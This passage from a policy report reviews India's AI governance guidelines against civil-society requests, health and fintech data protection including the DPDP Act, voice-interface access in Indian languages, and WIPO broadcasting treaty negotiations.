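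Amlan Mohanty, a member of the committee, called the approach light-touch but said the government would intervene on specific risks such as deepfakes, according to Lokmat Times' *India positions balanced AI regulation as model for global south*. The government has done so with new rules on AI-generated content, which require platforms to take down harmful material faster, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

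The committee also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, with a panel of experts to advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Nadkarni reports that the government set up the coordinating body in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group.

### How the guidelines compare with the requests

The committee received more than 2,500 submissions, so a match in the table below does not show that CIS caused the change. Some of the ratings are also debatable.

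| Request in March 2025 | Final guidelines, November 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set out the scope of AI at the start | A broad definition, in the glossary | Partly met |
| Emphasise humans in the loop | Human oversight is part of "people first" and a recommended safeguard | Met |
| Map global principles before choosing | Principles adapted from one Indian financial report | Not met |
| Justify the unusual life cycle stages | The committee mostly refers to developers, deployers and users, without explaining the change | Partly met |
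| Add rights and redress | Compulsory complaint systems, but new rights are only a possibility | Partly met |
| Check capacity and exclusion before using techno-legal measures | The committee discusses trade-offs but requires no such check | Partly met |
| Map existing laws and regulators' capacity | Sample lists of laws, a planned gap analysis and training for regulators | Partly met |
| Assess competition law | Market concentration listed as a risk, and a suggested seat for the competition regulator | Partly met |
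| Create copyright exceptions for AI | Support for an exception for text and data mining, with protection for owners | Partly met |
| Consult on copyright in AI output | Left to a separate government committee | Partly met |
| Use different tests for different sectors | Sector regulators take the lead | Met |
| Protect the secretariat from industry capture and include civil society | No cap on industry members and no reserved seat for civil society | Not met |
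| Assess risks before deployment | A national risk framework, but no general duty to assess first | Partly met |
| Open the incident database to researchers and civil society | Organisations and individuals can report, but the committee does not promise outsiders access to the data | Partly met |
| Use audits | Recommended as a voluntary measure | Met |
| Clarify the status of the Digital India Act | Amendments to the IT Act proposed instead | Not met |

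In most of the "partly met" rows, the committee accepted the aim but put off the work or made it optional. The two sides want a similar copyright law but disagree about what the current one allows, because the committee still thought fair dealing would not cover much AI training.

### Voluntary measures and the move towards a law

CIS wanted enforceable industry standards in 2018, but it was less firm about binding duties by March 2025. That month, Mohandas and colleagues suggested audits without saying that the law should require them, and they did not ask for a general AI law.

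Neither side has much evidence on whether voluntary measures work. The committee accepts that nobody can enforce them in court, and relies on reputation and pressure from competitors. It gives no figures on how often Indian companies keep such commitments. CIS's point about weak industry bodies was reasonable, but the 2018 paper didn't document any failures of self-regulation in AI. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, similarly argues that the voluntary pledges at international AI summits can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before.

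Regulators can impose some duties without a new law. The Reserve Bank gave banks until 30 June 2026 to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from advanced AI, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. This supports the committee's approach in sectors with a strong regulator, but it does less to help someone rejected by a company's recruitment software.

The government has since changed its mind about an AI law. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said existing laws had dealt with the first problems but India might need a dedicated one (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). By October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying the risks now warranted one (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

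This weakens the case for relying on voluntary measures, although the committee had always allowed for new laws if the risks changed. It doesn't settle whether the law should require the checks CIS wanted. Vaishnaw's consultation paper was due to cover safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 8 October, he promised it within a month. It was still delayed on 6 December, and MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

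### Who checks and who is consulted

Under the guidelines, regulators enforce the law, while companies certify themselves or hire auditors to check their voluntary commitments. The committee expects competitors and civil society to report violations, but they can report only what they can see, and companies may give sensitive risk reports to regulators in confidence. CIS asked in 2018 for outsiders to be allowed to audit government AI, but the committee has no general rule allowing this. Such a rule matters more now because ministries submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI after the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Nadkarni reports.

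The guidelines also lend some support to CIS's worry about independence. MeitY's role is both to promote AI and to guide its regulation. The drafting committee included officials, a law firm partner and a co-founder of the technology group iSPIRT, but nobody from a digital rights or consumer group. The people most likely to object were therefore not on the committee, though this doesn't prove that industry captured the process.

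Consultation has improved since 2018, when neither the Task Force nor NITI Aayog asked for comments. The 2025 draft drew submissions from think tanks, companies and individuals, among others, but the committee did not say which suggestions it rejected or why. Groups like CIS therefore can't easily tell whether anyone considered their arguments. Publishing a reply to the main points would be an easy way to fix this when the consultation on the new law begins.

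Critics had similar complaints about the summit. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026), an interview with two researchers at the non-profit IT for Change, opens with the objection that evidence, specifics and the affected communities were missing. No statement by Mohandas about the summit or the proposed law has turned up, and the March 2025 comments are her latest known contribution to national AI policy.

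## Data protection, voice interfaces and copyright

In April 2018, Mohandas and Amber Sinha commented on DISHA, a draft law on digital health records. The health ministry wanted to set up national and state electronic health authorities, and health information exchanges to pass patients' records between hospitals. India had no general privacy law at the time, so patients would have had to rely largely on DISHA for protection.

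### The health data bill

Mohandas and Sinha (2018), in *Comments on the Draft Digital Information Security in Healthcare Act*, liked the privacy provisions but found gaps in them. Patients could withdraw consent, for example, but the ministry hadn't explained whether hospitals would then delete their records or keep copies. It also hadn't explained what would happen to data collected without consent.

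The national authority would be responsible for security, but none of its members had to be a security specialist. It would also both manage and regulate the health data system. Mohandas and Sinha wanted separate committees for these jobs, including one to oversee the exchanges and another to handle breaches. They pointed out that the head of an exchange could start using patients' data before the authority had written any rules for using it.

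Hospitals would have three working days to tell patients about a breach, but no explicit duty to tell the authorities. Mohandas and Sinha wanted to add that duty, and cited American rules under which a healthcare provider must also tell prominent local media if a breach affects more than 500 people in a state.

Some of the comments are just proofreading (the ministry had barred "undercharged" insolvents from the authorities, instead of undischarged ones). Others are debatable, such as Mohandas and Sinha's view that the law should start everywhere at once, which would help patients who move between states. They accepted that some states were further along with digital records than others, so a single date would either delay those states or come before the rest were ready.

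Industry mainly objected that the draft was too strict. The Quint reported that Rahul Kumar of the security company WinMagic said most data protection laws let healthcare organisations process data if they have a legitimate interest in doing so. Mohandas also said the strict privacy provisions put the future of wearable devices in doubt, and she hoped a revised draft or later rules would clear this up.

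### Fintech privacy policies

In 2019, CIS read the privacy policies of 48 financial technology companies to check whether they followed India's existing privacy rules, which date from 2011. Mohandas (2019) described the results in *In India, Privacy Policies of Fintech Companies Pay Lip Service*. The rules require a company's policy to state what data the company collects and why, who else will receive the data, and how users can withdraw consent and complain. None of the 48 companies met every requirement.

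About 95% had a policy, but CIS couldn't find one for Airtel Payments Bank or BHIM UPI, two major payment services. Only 10% met the requirement on handling complaints, and 43% gave too little detail about security. Twenty-one companies said nothing about how long they kept data, and most of the other 27 said they would keep some of it forever. About 23% let users leave a mailing list or similar service but not withdraw consent altogether. Only PhonePe offered its policy in a language other than English.

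Mohandas blamed the rules as well as the companies, because companies could often comply with vaguely worded policies. Users had to accept the whole policy or go without the service. She thought the data protection bill then before the government would keep this blanket consent, and it would not require companies to tell users about every breach.

The study covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do. Mohandas began her article with CreditVidya, a company that had collected data through devotional and music apps to judge people's creditworthiness. An investigation uncovered this practice, which reading the company's privacy policy might well not have revealed.

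The Centre for Internet and Society lists *A Guide to Drafting Privacy Policy under the Personal Data Protection Bill* (September 2021) on Mohandas's author page, but her colleague Shweta Reddy wrote it. The guide is still useful on the cost of compliance, the usual argument against stricter rules. Reddy (2021) noted that some companies could not afford the necessary expertise. Under the 2019 bill, even a small website with only a contact form would have needed a policy, and templates were risky because each organisation uses data differently. A free guide makes the policy cheaper to write, but a small firm still has to find out what data it holds and change how it handles that data.

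### Health data in the EU and India

Mohandas returned to health data in July 2023 with *Health Data Management Policies*, which compared India's policies with the European Health Data Space, then still a proposal. The EU wanted doctors across its member states to have access to patients' records, and researchers and policymakers to be able to reuse the data. Researchers and policymakers would have to explain to a special body why they needed the data and, if they wanted data with names replaced by codes, why fully anonymous data wouldn't do.

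India had no single process like this. A 2022 health data policy allowed organisations that held records to release anonymised data themselves. Guidelines for the public health insurance scheme, published four months later, gave that role to a committee and did not mention the earlier policy.

Mohandas worried that a researcher could get treatment data by one route and insurance data by the other, then match the two to identify patients. She gave no example of this, but she was right that anonymisation is a weak safeguard if nobody checks who receives the data.

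She also noted that the EU could build on an existing data protection law, while India's health policies relied on definitions from bills that kept changing. Her main suggestion was to bring back DISHA, with a standard definition of health data and bodies to handle complaints. Presumably she meant a corrected version, since she and Sinha had found many faults in the original. She acknowledged that critics thought the EU's plan would give private companies too much health data.

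### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

India took six years to pass a general data protection law. The government set up an expert committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna in July 2017, and the Supreme Court ruled the next month that privacy is a fundamental right, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*. The committee's 2018 draft led to the 2019 bill, which MeitY withdrew in August 2022. MeitY published a new draft that November, according to KPMG's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022* (2022), and Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023.

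The Act addresses several of the points Mohandas made about fintech companies. Companies must report a breach to the new Data Protection Board and to every person affected. They must offer consent notices in English and 22 Indian languages. People can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and the company must then normally delete their data. Many other groups wanted similar changes, so these provisions aren't evidence that her article influenced the Act.

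The earlier bills, like the 2011 rules, treated health data as sensitive and gave it extra protection. The Act has only one category, personal data, and doesn't define health data. Bedi and Mohandas (2025), in *Do We Need a Separate Health Data Law in India?*, found no extra safeguards in the draft rules of January 2025 either. Ajaykumar, Basrur and Sharma, in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, call the Act market-friendly but weak on sensitive data. MeitY has since issued final rules, which Deloitte's *Strengthening India's healthcare ecosystem* calls the DPDP Rules, 2025.

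There is a reasonable case for a single category of personal data. Small firms don't have to work out which of their records are sensitive, and the government can still put extra duties on organisations that handle risky data by naming them "significant data fiduciaries". But a hospital's patients get the protection of those duties only if the government names the hospital.

In 2024, CIS held three roundtables on whether India needs a separate health data law. Some participants thought existing medical rules were enough, while others replied that the binding ones apply to doctors but not to the many companies that now collect health data. A new law could take years, and small and rural hospitals might be unable to comply with it. Because state governments are mainly responsible for health, a central regulator could also cause confusion about who handles complaints.

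Participants also said that agreeing to an operation does not mean agreeing to let a company train AI on the records, but that patients may have to sign a single form covering both. Participants suggested letting patients consent to each use separately.

Bedi and Mohandas recommend amending the DPDP Act first and passing a separate health data law later. But they say the feasibility of a central law needs more research, so the second recommendation is more of a preference than a finding. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still describes DISHA as an attempt at regulation.

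### Making Voices Heard

People operate a voice interface by speaking and listening instead of reading and typing. CIS studied these interfaces between 2019 and 2022. For people with little or no sight, speech may be the only way to use a device. It can also help people who can't read, or whose language is rarely written. The best example in Mohandas's policy brief is CGNet Swara, a service that lets people in central India report and hear news by phone in Gondi. Nearly two million people speak Gondi, but only about 100 can write it.

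Mohandas and colleagues mapped 23 voice interfaces and technologies available in India. For the brief, Mohandas instead used a count of 27 developers, all of which offered English and Hindi. The next most common languages were Tamil, Bengali and Kannada. Banks used voice systems most, followed by online shops. Only Google and Amazon claimed to have accessibility features, even though people with disabilities have the most to gain from voice interfaces.

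The project included three case studies:

- **Common Voice**, Mozilla's open collection of recordings, had more than 13,905 hours of speech in 76 languages by July 2021. To add a language, its speakers first translate most of the website and supply 5,000 sentences for people to read aloud.
- **Indic TTS**, a group of Indian research institutions with government funding, had collected about 40 hours of speech in 13 Indian languages. Its data is free, but startups had trouble finding it and using it in products.
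- **Niki**, an Indian startup's app, was one of only two in the mapping that served individuals directly. The other was Vokal, a question-and-answer service.

The totals for Common Voice and Indic TTS aren't directly comparable. Indic TTS was built to make computers speak, which takes clean recordings of a few people, while Common Voice was built to help them understand speech, which takes recordings of many people with different accents.

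Developers told CIS that data in most Indian languages was scarce. Startups often bought it from large companies such as Google or won it in contests those companies ran, so they depended on firms they might later compete with. Companies also had little reason to collect data in languages with few speakers. Mohandas thought India could learn from Rwanda, where a volunteer-driven startup had collected 1,211 hours of Kinyarwanda speech from more than 420 people.

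Better data would not be enough, because many of the people who could benefit were offline. At the end of 2019, Bihar and Uttar Pradesh had 21 internet subscribers for every 100 people, compared with almost 99 in Delhi. Blind people could also find public services hard to use, even with a phone and a connection. In Aarogya Setu, the government's Covid-19 app, screen-reading software did not always tell users whether something was a button or a link. The government added a phone line for people without smartphones, but Mohandas found no sign that it had improved the app.

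Voice assistants sometimes record people who haven't activated them, and the recordings can reveal sensitive information. Mohandas was also concerned that companies might share the recordings with the police. Most Indian developers sold their voice systems to other businesses and did not disclose how they stored recordings. Some banks had begun to identify customers by voice, which links a person's voice to their finances.

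Mohandas wanted the data protection bill to list voice as biometric data, which would have made it sensitive and required explicit consent. She also wanted public money for research, more community collections of voice data, and free licences for startups, which would share any revenue they later made from the data. For the licensing idea, she cited an article on patents that she and F. Ali wrote for *The Hindu* in March 2017.

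These proposals conflict to some extent. An open dataset is useful because anyone can download it, but that also makes it hard to withdraw a recording or control its use. According to the brief, the 2019 bill would have prohibited processing sensitive data outside India, which could have been a serious problem for an international project like Common Voice. One solution would be to apply the strictest rules only to voiceprints, the measurements that identify a speaker, and lighter rules to recordings that volunteers donate, but the brief doesn't develop such a distinction. The DPDP Act has no separate category for biometric data, so voice gets the same basic protection as other personal data.

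The brief's description of the market is now out of date. In July 2022, MeitY launched Bhashini, a public platform for translation and speech in Indian languages. Google added Hindi and eight other Indian languages to Gemini Live, its spoken chatbot, in October 2024. Researchers at IIT Madras released a dataset that year with 7,348 hours of speech from more than 16,000 people, in the 22 languages the constitution recognises. Gondi isn't one of them, so Mohandas's concern about smaller languages still seems justified.

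### Copyright at the World Intellectual Property Organization

In March 2023, Mohandas represented CIS at the 43rd session of WIPO's copyright committee. Governments were negotiating a treaty to protect broadcasters and discussing copyright exceptions for libraries, archives, teaching, research and people with disabilities.

The treaty is about the broadcast signal, not the programme it carries. Even if a channel doesn't own a film it shows, it could stop someone from retransmitting its broadcast. The hardest questions were about how much control a broadcaster should have over recordings of the signal.

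In her notes, Mohandas mostly reported what others said. Britain, the United States and Japan, among others, wanted better protection against piracy. India thought the new draft covered online piracy better and supported finishing the treaty. Colombia wanted the draft to say that countries "shall" allow exceptions, rather than "may". The United States and Singapore worried that broadcasters' rights might never expire.

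Mohandas gave her own position in a short statement for CIS on the first day. She objected that the draft set no time limit on rights, so traditional broadcasters and streamers could hold them forever. She also thought the exceptions were too narrow and should be mandatory, because without them broadcasters would gain rights over openly licensed works and works whose copyright had expired. She was much more critical of the draft than the Indian government was.

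The committee's chair answered some of these concerns by saying that the treaty would protect the live signal, not the content, and that it focused on traditional broadcasters rather than other services. In principle, then, anyone could still copy an old film from another source. But Communia, a group that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that a broadcaster may have the only good copy of a historic event. Controlling the recorded signal could then amount to controlling the work.

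Broadcasters and sports organisations supported the draft, according to the International Publishers Association's *SCCR 43 Blog Day 1*. The Philippines has since argued that further delay leaves broadcasters exposed, particularly in developing countries (Newsbytes.PH, *PH presses WIPO to finalize long-delayed Broadcasting Treaty*, 2026). Piracy can be a problem for broadcasters, but it doesn't explain why they would need rights without a time limit.

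Governments were also divided over exceptions. African countries wanted to work towards binding international rules that would let libraries and universities share material across borders. The EU preferred non-binding guidance, and France said existing treaties were flexible enough. The United States said the committee had not fully discussed text and data mining, a topic relevant to CIS's later comments on AI training. The committee agreed to start negotiating objectives and principles for exceptions and to revise the broadcasting draft, according to Creative Commons' *CC at WIPO SCCR 43* (2023).

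The treaty remains unfinished. WIPO's *SCCR 48 Summary* reports that governments still disagreed about recordings and exceptions at the May 2026 session. African countries said their support for a final treaty conference would depend on similar progress towards binding exceptions, Third World Network reported. The committee agreed to begin work on a text about exceptions, its first since 2018, according to Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast*. Its next session was due in December 2026, according to Hackett's *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO* (2026).
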